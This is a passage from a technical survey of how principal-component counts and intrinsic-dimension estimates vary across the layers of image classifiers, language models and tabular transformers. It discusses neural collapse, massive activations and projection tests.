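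Some classifiers have far fewer than two hundred important components. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that 14 to 16 of 512 components hold 95% of the variance in ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, and that projecting onto them barely changes accuracy. For the same activations, a 95% threshold can't give a lower count than a 90% threshold, so this gap must come from the networks or the data.

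Ansuini and colleagues then repeated both measurements on a VGG-16 with random weights. The component profile looked much the same as in the trained network, but the intrinsic-dimension profile was nearly flat. In the trained network, the intrinsic-dimension estimate was higher in the middle layers and lower in the last hidden layer than it was with random weights. They attribute the flat profile to random weights acting roughly like a rotation, which leaves the distances between points almost unchanged.

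This is a serious warning about threshold counts, because a profile that exists before training can't be evidence of what the network has learned. But the comparison may be weaker evidence against these counts than it looks, because each category supplied only 500 images. If the component analysis used those same sets, no 90% count could exceed about 450, and this ceiling would have made the trained and untrained profiles more alike.

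### Brightness and random labels

Ansuini and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found no early rise in estimated dimension. They suspected that the rise in larger networks comes from removing variation unrelated to the labels, such as lighting. To test this, they added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for every pixel. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% of them correctly, and the estimated dimension across its layers rose and then fell.

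The same mechanism should affect component counts. The added brightness puts a large variance along one direction of the input, which lowers most counts there. An early layer that does not respond to overall brightness removes that direction, so each remaining component has a larger share of the variance.

In another experiment, a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels could fit the training images only by memorising them, which it did without error. The estimated dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of falling, and almost reached the limit of ten set by the width of the output layer. The fall in the later layers therefore depends on the labels matching what the images show.

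Wrong labels affect component counts less consistently. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts the components that hold 99% of the variance within each class, after corrupting some of the labels. With more corruption, the counts rose in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, but fell in AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These counts are for the corrupted training data. On the original training data, the counts rose with corruption. A rising count is therefore not a reliable sign of memorisation unless the researcher also says how the images were grouped.

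### Expansion and compression in smaller networks

*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) found a similar rise and fall in a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. It too measured each class separately. One estimator used nearest neighbours, and the other used distances along a graph linking each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, which captures the cloud's shape at a larger scale. The estimates were on the order of ten, in layers with up to 25,088 units.

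They also traced the changes to particular operations. ReLU multiplied the estimated dimension by about 1.16 on average, and most of the compression came from the weights. Doubling the width of the intermediate layers improved accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but hardly changed the dimensions, so width was not the main cause of the rise and fall in this network.

Their untrained networks behaved differently from Ansuini's. In the untrained ResNet, the nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension rose almost steadily with depth. Training raised this estimate slightly in the early layers and lowered it considerably in the last ones. It raised the larger-scale estimate in every layer of the ResNet, including the last.

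An untrained profile can therefore be flat or rising. Both groups used nearest-neighbour methods, so the choice of rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference. Architecture is a more likely cause, because skip connections, pooling and depth all affect how random weights stretch the distances between points, but the image sets also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this. A researcher needs a baseline from an untrained copy of the network under study, not from another architecture.

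### What recent work changes

In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) also found a rise followed by a fall with all three estimators they applied. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, again with 500 images at a time from seven ImageNet categories. With their preferred estimator, the peak came 22% to 24% of the way through AlexNet and VGG-16, and 43% to 47% of the way through the ResNets.

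The height of the peak is far less certain. Huang and colleagues estimate dimension by comparing the activations with simulated clouds of points of known dimension. They compare the distances from each point to its neighbours and the angles between the directions to those neighbours. When they matched only the spread of the angles and let the average differ, the peaks were between 115 and 248. When they required both to match, the estimates for the same activations in those layers were between 17 and 37.

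Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next if each layer is Lipschitz, meaning that, for some constant *L*, two outputs are never more than *L* times as far apart as their inputs. Standard convolutions, ReLU, pooling and skip connections all satisfy this condition.

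The proof compares the amount of data in small balls around an input and its output. In a *d*-dimensional cloud, the amount of data within a distance *r* of a point shrinks like *r*ᵈ as *r* gets smaller. A Lipschitz layer sends every point within *r* of an input to a point within *Lr* of the corresponding output, so the output ball must hold at least as much data as the input ball. If the output had a higher dimension, the amount in its ball would shrink faster and eventually fall below the amount in the input ball, which is impossible. A layer therefore can't turn a curve into a surface, though it can bend the curve so that it spans a hundred linear directions.

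The rising estimates may reflect changes in the distances between points rather than a rise in the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer found, mainly in language models, that the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in the early layers. This moves the ratios between them towards 1, and the estimators give a high dimension for such ratios. The brightness experiment is consistent with this. Adding an independent source of variation can't lower the true dimension of the digit images, yet the estimate fell from 13 to 3 because the added variation stretched the cloud of points along one line.

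Schulte and Rügamer also calculated the entropy of the eigenvalues, whose exponential is the entropy effective rank. The entropy's profile closely resembled that of the estimated intrinsic dimension, and they report the same connection in convolutional networks and vision transformers. This revises the 2019 conclusion that PCA misses the rise and fall, because a measure that uses the whole spectrum can reproduce the pattern that the 90% threshold missed. The similarity doesn't prove a common cause, and because the comparison used trained networks, it doesn't overturn the finding about random weights.

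### Why ten classes can leave nine components

Recanatesi and colleagues also worked out why training might compress the last layers. Networks usually learn from small random batches of images, which makes the weight updates noisy. The researchers modeled this in a simplified two-layer network by adding random noise of variance σ² to the output weights. Averaging over the noise adds a term to the training error, equal to σ² times the sum of the squared hidden activations. Any activation in a direction that the output weights ignore increases this penalty without reducing the error, so training tends to remove it. If the hidden activations could take any values, the best activation vector for an image would depend only on its label, so all images of a class would have the same activation vector.

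That is half of neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. The other half is that the class means end up equally far from their common centre and from each other, so three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.

The spectrum follows from this geometry. Suppose there are *C* classes of equal size, and after centring each class mean *m* has length *r*. The means add up to zero, so they span at most *C* − 1 directions. Equal spacing makes the dot product of any two different means −*r*²/(*C* − 1). The *C* × *C* table of dot products then has one eigenvalue of zero and *C* − 1 eigenvalues of *r*²*C*/(*C* − 1). Dividing by the number of classes gives the variances along the principal components:

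λ₁ = λ₂ = … = λ_(C−1) = *r*²/(*C* − 1), and all the others are zero.

Ten classes therefore give nine equal eigenvalues and a sharp elbow. Real networks keep some variation within each class, and its effect on the count depends heavily on the rule. The second column below assumes a 512-unit layer with 20% of the variance spread evenly across the other 503 directions.

| Rule | Complete collapse | 20% of variance left over |
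|---|---|---|
| Largest drop or largest ratio | 9 | 9 |
| Participation ratio | 9 | 14 |
| Entropy effective rank | 9 | 33 |
| 90% threshold | 9 | 261 |

This situation suits an elbow rule best. A strict threshold can miss the structure completely, which may be why Garg and colleagues found 36 to 42 components rather than nine in the last block of their CIFAR-10 network.

Their CIFAR-100 network is harder to explain this way. One hundred equally spaced class means would need 99 components, but three of the last four layers had only 31 to 42, so those layers can't have reached the arrangement that neural collapse predicts. The small images and the tail pattern better explain the low counts. The last convolutional layer had 212 components, enough for 99 class directions plus some variation within classes.

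Neural collapse also can't directly explain the falls that Ansuini and Recanatesi measured within single classes. A table with only one class has no differences between class means to count. Shrinking a class evenly in all directions doesn't change its variance shares or distance ratios, so the estimates would stay the same until the class became a single point. For those estimates to fall, training must compress some directions within a class more than others.

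Theory suggests that the elbow should sharpen gradually with depth in tables that mix the classes. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) studies linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions such as ReLU. Under its assumptions, each hidden layer's weight matrix has one large singular value per class, the rest are small, and the directions of the large ones line up from layer to layer. Each layer therefore shrinks the variance outside these directions relative to the variance inside them. If the small singular values are half the size of the large ones, this relative variance falls by a factor of four at each layer, and by a factor of about a thousand over five layers.

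Real networks may separate the classes much more abruptly. In a trained ResNet-152, Doimo found a single dense cluster of activations at layer 34 and two at layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Clusters for individual categories appeared only around layer 140, so an elbow at the number of classes minus one would be unlikely before then.

With a thousand classes, complete collapse requires 999 equal eigenvalues. ResNet-18 has only 512 units in its last hidden layer, so its class means can't all be equally spaced. Even a wider layer's spectrum might have no sharp elbow. Doimo could reconstruct how the categories are related from the clusters in ResNet-152's output layer, because similar categories lay closer together. This uneven spacing gives the class directions unequal variances, so the spectrum can slope smoothly even if every class forms a tight cluster.

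## How the count changes with depth in transformers

In image classifiers, the component count rises and falls partly because layer width changes. Transformers avoid this problem because every layer outputs vectors of the same width. In many language models, though, a few enormous activations account for nearly all the variance in the middle layers, so most rules return a count of one there.

### The residual stream and massive activations

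A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer then does two things. Attention copies information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both usually read a normalised copy of the stream and add their results to the original:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output.

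After layer 10 (counting from 0), the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the additions from eleven layers, so anything an early layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few units at a few tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues named them in 2024 and found that their size hardly depends on the input. The tokens that carry them, often including the first token of a text, also receive a large share of the attention. A likely reason is that attention weights must add up to one, so when there is nothing useful to copy, the weight must still go to tokens where it does no harm.

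Early feed-forward networks produce these huge values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* identifies the two earlier feed-forward networks that contribute most along the middle layer's PC1, which are in layers 3 and 4 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 1 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary tokens don't have the huge values, and for the tokens that do, normalisation shrinks the activations before the next layer uses them. The model can therefore keep processing text in many directions even though a single principal component explains almost all the variance in its residual stream.

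### How much variance PC1 holds

In the middle layers, PC1's share of the variance ranges from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and three of the Pythia models fall between 93% and 97%. PC1 mainly reflects the length of a token's activation vector. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between a token's PC1 score and this length is above 0.999.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the shares of variance for every layer of Pythia-160M. The last column shows limits on the participation ratio, which can be calculated from the shares of the first two components alone. The ratio is highest if the other 766 components share the remaining variance equally, and lowest if as many of them as possible are as large as PC2.

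| Where in Pythia-160M | PC1 | PC2 | PC1, untrained | Participation ratio, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% | 22–180 |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 4.4–4.6% | 21–81 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% | 12–21 |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% | 2.8 |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.6% | 1.1 |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 1.2% | 4.1–4.5% | 1.3 |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% | 4.0–4.7 |
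| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% | 2.4 |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% | 41–194 |

From layer 3 to layer 7, PC1 alone accounts for more than 90% of the variance, so a 90% threshold gives a count of one. The untrained networks have no such dip at any depth. The count partly recovers at the end, which may be because later layers cancel the massive activations or because they add so much other variance that PC1's share falls. The shares alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

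The end of the profile also varies between models. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains 94% of the variance at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12, but only 11% at the last layer, even before the final normalisation.

### One large direction in the ten-unit layer

Adding one unit to the ten-unit layer from earlier sections can make the count collapse. The layer's eigenvalues are 40, 25, 15, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. If an eleventh unit varies independently of the others with a variance of 1,900, the original ten directions stay the same, but the new PC1 holds 95% of the variance.

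| Rule | Original layer | With the extra direction |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Entropy effective rank | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 90% threshold | 6 | 1 |
| 99% threshold | 9 | 4 |
| Chord rule, excluding the elbow | 3 | 1 |

A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. If PC1 holds a share *w* of the variance, a threshold *t* above *w* covers only

(*t* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

of the variance outside PC1. Here a 99% threshold covers 80% of it, which is why the rule counts PC1 plus three others. With *w* at 99.9%, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, a researcher would need a threshold of 99.99% to cover 90% of the remaining variance.

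A small number of tokens can produce a variance this large. If a fraction *f* of the tokens lies a distance *M* from the rest along one direction, the variance along that direction is *f*(1 − *f*)*M*². With one such token in every 128, a variance of 1,900 requires a distance of about 495. A typical activation in the original layer lies about 10 from the mean, so this token is roughly 50 times as far out.

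The formula also makes the count depend on the length of the texts, even when the network and its ordinary activations stay the same. If only the first token is massive, a smaller share of tokens is massive in longer texts. With one massive token in 512, the extra variance falls from 1,900 to 478 and PC1's share falls to 83%. With one in 2,048, the extra variance falls to 120, PC1's share falls to 54%, and the participation ratio rises to 2.9.

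Pythia-160M shows the same trend at layer 6. PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in chunks of 128 tokens, 67% in chunks of 512, and 33% in contexts of 2,049 tokens. The longest contexts also joined separate texts, so length wasn't the only difference.

### Removing the effect, and where the remedies fail

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token of each text, which works very well for some models and hardly at all for others. The table gives PC1's share at the middle layer for texts of up to 128 tokens. Special tokens are markers that the model's software adds, such as a beginning-of-text marker.

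| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The two Llama rows come from the same network. When the software doesn't add a beginning marker, dropping the first position no longer solves the problem, so massive activations must also occur elsewhere in the text. A researcher who drops the first position, following one paper, but uses the tokenizer settings from another could easily miss this.

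Filtering by vector length doesn't require knowing where the massive tokens are. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, excluding tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length removed 0.8% of tokens, or about one per 128-token context, and cut PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cut-offs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result. At layer 30, however, the 20-times cut-off removed nothing and left PC1 with 75% of the variance, while the lower cut-offs reduced its share to 8%. Filtering each layer separately may also leave different sets of tokens at different layers, so it is safer to exclude a token from every layer if it is massive at any of them.

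A third option is to subtract PC1 from the activation matrix and count the components that remain. In the enlarged ten-unit layer, this restores the original spectrum exactly because the massive direction is perpendicular to the others. In a real layer, PC1 may also include some ordinary variation, and one subtraction isn't enough if massive tokens point in two different directions. Subtracting PC1 from every layer is also a problem because PC1 may be an ordinary component at the ends of the network. It helps to report the count both with and without PC1. The subtraction is only used to measure the other components, and doesn't imply that the network can do without PC1.

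The last option is to normalise each token's vector before the analysis, as the model does before using it. This limits how far any token can lie from the others, but also discards real differences in length. Normalising has to come before centring. Suppose one token's vector in a text of 100 tokens is 1,000 times as long as the rest. Centring first would subtract about a hundredth of that vector, which is still ten times the length of an ordinary one, from every token's vector. The ordinary tokens would then all point in nearly the same direction, and scaling them to equal length afterwards wouldn't fix this.

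Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them as tokens, can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, PC1 accounts for 96% of the variance of the patch activations at layer 8. Earlier researchers had found that such models use some background patches to store intermediate results, and had given the models extra tokens, called registers, for this purpose. In a version of DINOv2 trained with registers, PC1 accounts for 4% of the patch variance. Adding registers changes the network itself, so the two figures come from different models.

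### Published profiles for language models

In an early study, *The Shape of Learning* (2023), Anton Razzhigaev and colleagues measured PC1's share of the variance at each layer. They called this share anisotropy, meaning unevenness across directions. In decoders, the transformers that generate text, it followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers. In encoders, which read a whole text at once, it varied less from layer to layer. Massive activations are a likely cause of the bell, since the measure doesn't exclude them. The shares for Pythia-160M follow roughly the same curve, except for the bump at the last layer.

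The profile is very different for what the layers read from the stream. In *Layer-Wise Dynamic Rank for Compressing Large Language Models*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy effective rank of LLaMA-7B's attention weights in order to compress the model. They first scaled the weights using statistics of the incoming activations, which gives more influence to directions that real text uses heavily. They grouped the 32 layers in pairs, and the effective rank of the value matrices, which determine the content that attention copies, was 118 in the first pair, 592 in the third, 1,148 in the fourteenth and 846 in the last.

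The middle layers are almost one-dimensional in one kind of profile and have around a thousand dimensions in the other. These results are compatible because a few tokens can make PC1 dominate the stream while attention reads many other directions from ordinary tokens. Mi and colleagues do not remove massive activations, but LLaMA normalises the stream before these weights act on it, which limits their effect.

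The query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, had much lower effective ranks, with listed values from 7 to 33 for queries and from 6 to 15 for keys. The activation statistics weren't centred, so a large mean could partly explain these low ranks. None of these figures is a component count for the residual stream itself.

The problem probably does not seriously affect the Llama 3 profile from Chun and colleagues. The profile's rows come from the last tokens of sentences, whereas massive activations in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B occur mostly at the first token, provided the beginning marker is present.

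Another problem with using every token is that activations from the same text can be similar, and the amount of similarity can change with depth. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the similarity between a model's activations at two positions in the same text, using the average dot product of standardised activations. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between distant positions was greater in deeper layers. They attribute this to deep layers representing things like the topic, which stay the same over long stretches of text. As supporting evidence, they found that in artificial text with known hidden variables, the activations kept representing a variable for much of the stretch it governed.

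Neighbouring tokens give less independent rows of the activation matrix in deep layers than in early ones. Suppose two layers each have a true participation ratio of 1,000, and a researcher records 10,000 tokens. If the early layer's vector changes every two tokens and the late layer's every ten, their activation matrices have 5,000 and 1,000 distinct rows. The approximation *dN*/(*d* + *N*), where *d* is the true participation ratio and *N* is the number of distinct rows, then gives measured values of 833 and 500. The count appears to fall with depth although the true dimensionality is the same. Taking one token from each of many texts avoids this.

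### Spectra within a single prompt

Some recent profiles repeat the calculation for each prompt, using that prompt's tokens as the rows. This measures how much the positions within a prompt differ. If a layer represented only the topic of a text, every token in a prompt would have the same vector, so each prompt would have no components, even though the same layer could have hundreds across thousands of texts.

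Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, calculated such spectra for 14 language models and 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. In 99.97% of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model, the entropy effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose. The rise from the minimum to the end of the network averaged 23, and its size depends heavily on the prompt. Text length, the number and length of the answer options, and the overall size of the activations together explained 62% of the variation in the rise, but only 5% of the variation in the depth of the minimum.

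Eliasof interprets the profile as compression of the whole prompt, followed by a comparison of the possible answers. Replacing the answers with placeholders did not remove the compression but weakened the later links between tokens in different answers, which supports the idea that the model compares answers after compressing the prompt.

Massive activations could explain much of the first half. One enormous token in a prompt is enough to bring the effective rank close to one. Enrique Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue for this cause in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026). Other details of Eliasof's results fit it too:

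- In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came 11% of the way through the network, at about layer 3. That is one of the two layers whose feed-forward networks contribute most to the middle layer's PC1. (The measurements were several layers apart, so the match is approximate.)
- At the minimum, feed-forward networks lowered the effective rank and attention raised it, in all six combinations of model and data set tested.
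- Asking the model to inspect the answers instead of choosing one left the compressed layers almost unchanged.

As a check, Eliasof scaled all the token vectors to the same length, and 91% of the profiles still had a minimum inside the network. But this scaling came after centring, so, for the reason given above, it can't rule out massive activations. Dropping the massive tokens before centring would be a better test.

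### A rise and fall in tabular models

TabPFN-3, the transformer for data tables, shows the opposite pattern, with the most components in the middle layers. It reads a table in which only some rows are labelled and predicts the missing labels. In the main part of the network, each row is a vector of 512 numbers that passes through 24 layers. Gong and colleagues studied 272 classification data sets and counted components over the unlabelled rows.

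On average, the 90% count rose by 10.95 between layers 0 and 9 and by 0.95 between layers 9 and 17, then fell by 10.55 by layer 23. The last layer therefore had only about 1.4 components more than the first. The rise and fall also appeared with other thresholds:

| Variance threshold | Highest count ÷ first-layer count | Highest count ÷ last-layer count |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.80 |
| 85% | 2.40 | 2.57 |
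| 90% | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| 95% | 2.54 | 1.84 |

The drop in the count over the last layers looks smaller at higher thresholds. This would happen if most of the variance in those layers were in a few directions and the rest were spread over many small components.

Gong and colleagues don't correct for massive activations specifically, but two results are evidence that these activations don't cause the pattern. The pattern barely changed when the rows were rescaled to equal length. More importantly, a dominant PC1 would reduce the 90% count to one, but here the count is highest at the depths where it usually dips in language models.

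How the count changes with depth depends on training. When Gong and colleagues replaced the weights of the 24 layers with random ones, the count stayed the same from the first layer to the last on four data sets. It also depends on the order of the trained layers, since shuffling or reversing them largely removed the fall in the later layers.

The count also rose and then fell in four related models, but in very different proportions. In TabPFN-v2, the highest count was 3.6 times the first and 1.4 times the last. In TabICL, it was 1.8 times the first and 3.9 times the last. In an ordinary supervised transformer for tables, it was only 1.1 times the first but 2.3 times the last. A late fall is therefore not specific to models that learn from labelled examples in their input, although the strong early rise may be.

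A smaller experiment gives weaker evidence about depth. Gong and colleagues trained miniature versions with three, four and five layers, and the count fell only in the five-layer network. Its counts were 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the rise and the fall each amount to one component crossing the threshold.

The late fall in the count can come after the network's prediction has settled. For 72% of the unlabelled rows, the predicted class had settled by layer 9 and didn't change at the later layers the researchers used to sort predictions, but the counts for these rows still fell sharply near the end. In data sets with a larger fall, the separation between competing classes tended to increase more, which resembles what happens in the late layers of image classifiers.

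### Transformers with a known answer

For most networks, no one knows how many directions a layer should need. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built a task for which they could calculate this number. Five hidden processes ran side by side, each producing one symbol at every step. The researchers encoded each combination of five symbols as a single token, so the data did not explicitly show that there were five processes.

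To predict the next token, a network has to keep track of what the earlier tokens imply about the hidden processes. For a process with three possible states, this takes three probabilities. They add up to one, so only two can vary freely. (Two of the five processes had a more general kind of state, but also needed two numbers.) There are two natural ways to store this information:

- Separately for each process, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.
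- Jointly for every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

With a 95% threshold, the predicted counts are 10 and 135. The second count is well below 242 because many of the joint dimensions have little variance. A threshold can therefore miss nearly half the dimensions even when the structure is perfectly known.

The main network had four layers and a width of 120. Before training, it took about 100 components to explain 95% of the variance. The count fell below ten early in training and then settled at 11, very close to the prediction for separate storage. The researchers found similar results with a width of 480, which leaves room for all 242 dimensions. The wider network matters because a network of width 120 couldn't have matched the joint prediction of 135, so its result alone might reflect a lack of space.

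Massive activations can't have dominated this measurement, because a PC1 with more than 95% of the variance would have given a count of one. Shai and colleagues also checked that the components corresponded to the five processes by varying one process at a time and counting the components that responded. The five counts added up to 14, while the data from all five tests together needed 12 components. The directions for the five processes therefore overlapped only a little.

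The embedding represents the current symbols rather than the hidden states, so its predicted count is different. Three of the processes had three possible symbols and two had four, so telling the symbols apart takes 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. The learned embedding matrix had about 12 non-negligible singular values. In this network, theory predicts a fall from 12 to 10 as the representation changes from symbols to hidden states.

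The count can be low even when the task needs more dimensions. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the network's best estimates of the five processes depend on one another, so storing them separately lost useful information. The networks still went through a stage with about ten components early in training. With 20% of the tokens randomised, the count stayed close to that level, and with more noise it gradually rose.

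The count can also fail to reveal a structure that is present. Shai and colleagues repeated the test with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. In narrow networks of the simplest type, about 10 components explained 95% of the variance. In wider ones, the variance was spread more smoothly over many components, but a linear formula could still recover all five processes from the activations.

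## Whether the components with most variance matter to the output

Variance measures how much a layer's activations differ from input to input. Later layers may respond strongly to some of those differences and ignore others, so a component count can't establish on its own that the counted directions matter. A projection test checks this by removing the uncounted components and measuring how much worse the network performs:

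1. Run a sample of inputs through the network, and find the layer's mean activation vector *m* and its principal components *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on.
2. For each new input, replace the layer's activation vector *x* with *m* + Σ((*x* − *m*) · *v*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ, where the sum runs over the top *k* components.
3. Pass the result to the next layer, leave all the weights as they are, and record the accuracy or the loss.
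4. Repeat for other values of *k*.

The formula sets every discarded component to its average value, whereas an ablation test sets only a few chosen components to their averages and keeps the rest.

The component with the least variance can contribute the most to the next layer. The ten-unit layer has eigenvalues of 40, 25, 15, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Suppose the next layer has one unit for each component, with a weight of 1 for the first nine components and 10 for the tenth. Each component contributes its variance multiplied by the squared weight, so the tenth supplies 100 of the 199 units of variance in the next layer's weighted sums. Keeping the top three components preserves 80% of the ten-unit layer's variance but only 40% of the variance in those sums. Four components (the tenth and the first three) are enough to preserve 90% of the variance in the sums, but adding components in order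 of variance would require all ten. Levin, Leen and Moody ranked components by this product of variance and squared weight in 1993.

### Projection, new classifiers and retraining

Many experiments train a new classifier on the top *k* components instead of running the rest of the network. This tests only whether the components contain the information needed to classify the inputs. The original network's later layers might still fail if given only those components.

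Suppose a layer has fully collapsed onto three categories, so that its activations sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on zero, and the output weights for each category point towards its own corner. The two components have equal variance, so PCA may return any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane. If the first runs parallel to one side, the corners lie at −0.87, 0 and 0.87 along it, and a new classifier can separate all three categories using this number alone. But projecting the activations onto this component moves the middle category to the centre of the triangle, where the original output weights give every category the same score.

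Training a narrower network, as Santos's and Garg's groups did, tests whether a network of that size can learn the task. The new network may solve it in a different way, so its success is weak evidence about which directions the original network used.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2023

Raghu and colleagues ran an early projection test on a modern network in 2017. They trained two copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. In each copy, they kept the components that held 99% of a layer's variance. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the same images' scores were most correlated. They ranked the directions by this correlation and projected the layer onto the top *k* without retraining.

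In a fully connected layer of 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Keeping individual units worked much less well, whether the researchers chose them at random or by how active they were. The useful directions were spread over many units. When the researchers kept the top 20 directions but restricted them to the 100 best-matching units, accuracy was lower than with the 20 directions alone.

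Variance served only as a first filter, so this result does not show that 25 principal components are important. Directions that two separately trained networks had in common ranked higher in the final ranking, and such directions are especially likely to be relevant to the task. A high-variance direction found in only one of the networks would rank low.

Small component counts are also less surprising in a classifier with ten categories, because its ten output units depend on at most ten directions in the last hidden layer, however wide that layer is. Projecting the activations onto those directions would leave every output unchanged. The leading principal components are close to these directions in some networks, such as the ResNets and the DenseNet in the 2026 study that kept their accuracy with 14 to 16 components, but they need not be in others.

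Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Principal Component Networks*, chose components by variance alone. They trained a wide network for a short time, ran PCA on the input to each layer, and kept the components whose variance exceeded a threshold. They then rewrote each layer's weights in terms of those components and continued training, which let the network adapt. Rewriting the weights in terms of all the components would leave the output unchanged, so any change in the output before further training comes from the components they dropped.

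The 2022 version of *Principal Component Networks* reports the number of high-variance dimensions in a widened ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The input to the network's last block has 256 dimensions, and at most 42 of them had a variance above 0.5, which was 5% of the largest variance after training. This is another counting rule, and its count depends on the scale of the activations because the threshold is an absolute number.

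| Network and data | Trainable weights | Accuracy | Weights after the cut | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv4, CIFAR-10 | 2.43 million | 75.16% | 0.10 million | 77.25% |
| Wide ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4.33 million | 93.60% | 1.32 million | 93.52% |
| The same, with a deeper cut | 4.33 million | 93.60% | 0.47 million | 92.50% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 143.7 million | 70.99% | 27.2 million | 70.27% |
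| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.0 million | 77.52% | 62.4 million | 77.64% |

Accuracy held up well, but the researchers made the cut after only 15 of the wide ResNet-20's 182 passes through the training data, so the weights could adjust to whatever was missing during the remaining 167. The table is good evidence that the leading directions are a sufficient starting point for learning the task, but much weaker evidence that a fully trained network could do without the others.

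Compressing Conv4 probably improved its accuracy by reducing overfitting rather than by finding better directions. Its first fully connected layer holds 86% of the original weights, and when Waleffe and Rekatsinas left that layer uncompressed, accuracy returned to the baseline. This didn't happen when they left any other layer uncompressed.

Conv4 also shows that the count can grow without much benefit. At the input to the same layer, about 50 of 8,192 directions had a variance above 0.1 after two passes through the data, when test accuracy was 70%. By the fifth pass there were about 200, and accuracy had peaked at 75%. Waleffe and Rekatsinas conjecture that most of the additional directions were noise. Projecting the activations at the fifth pass onto their first 50 directions would test this directly.

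Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, trained new classifiers on the components of a ResNet-18 that scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10. They standardised the activations at nine points in the network, projected them onto different numbers of components, and trained three kinds of classifier:

- Nearest neighbours, which gives an image the most common label among the ten most similar training images.
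- Nearest class centre, which chooses the category with the closest average.
- A support vector machine, which separates categories with flat boundaries.

Nearest neighbours and nearest class centre reached their best accuracy with about 100 components at every depth. In the first half of the network, adding more components made nearest neighbours less accurate and left nearest class centre unchanged, but the support vector machine kept improving until it had all the components. The low-variance directions in those layers must therefore contain information about the categories that the other two classifiers couldn't use.

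All three methods matched the full network with ten components or fewer from the fifth of the eight residual blocks onwards. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. Throughout the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that level held only 20% to 40% of the variance.

Neural collapse explains these percentages well. When ten classes collapse completely, the variance is split equally among nine components, so two or three of them hold 22% to 33% of it. A new classifier can tell ten tight clusters apart in two or three dimensions. These results show that a 90% variance threshold can greatly overstate how many components a classifier needs. They don't imply that two components would pass a projection test, because the network's own later layers might not be able to separate the clusters, as the triangle example shows.

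### Language models

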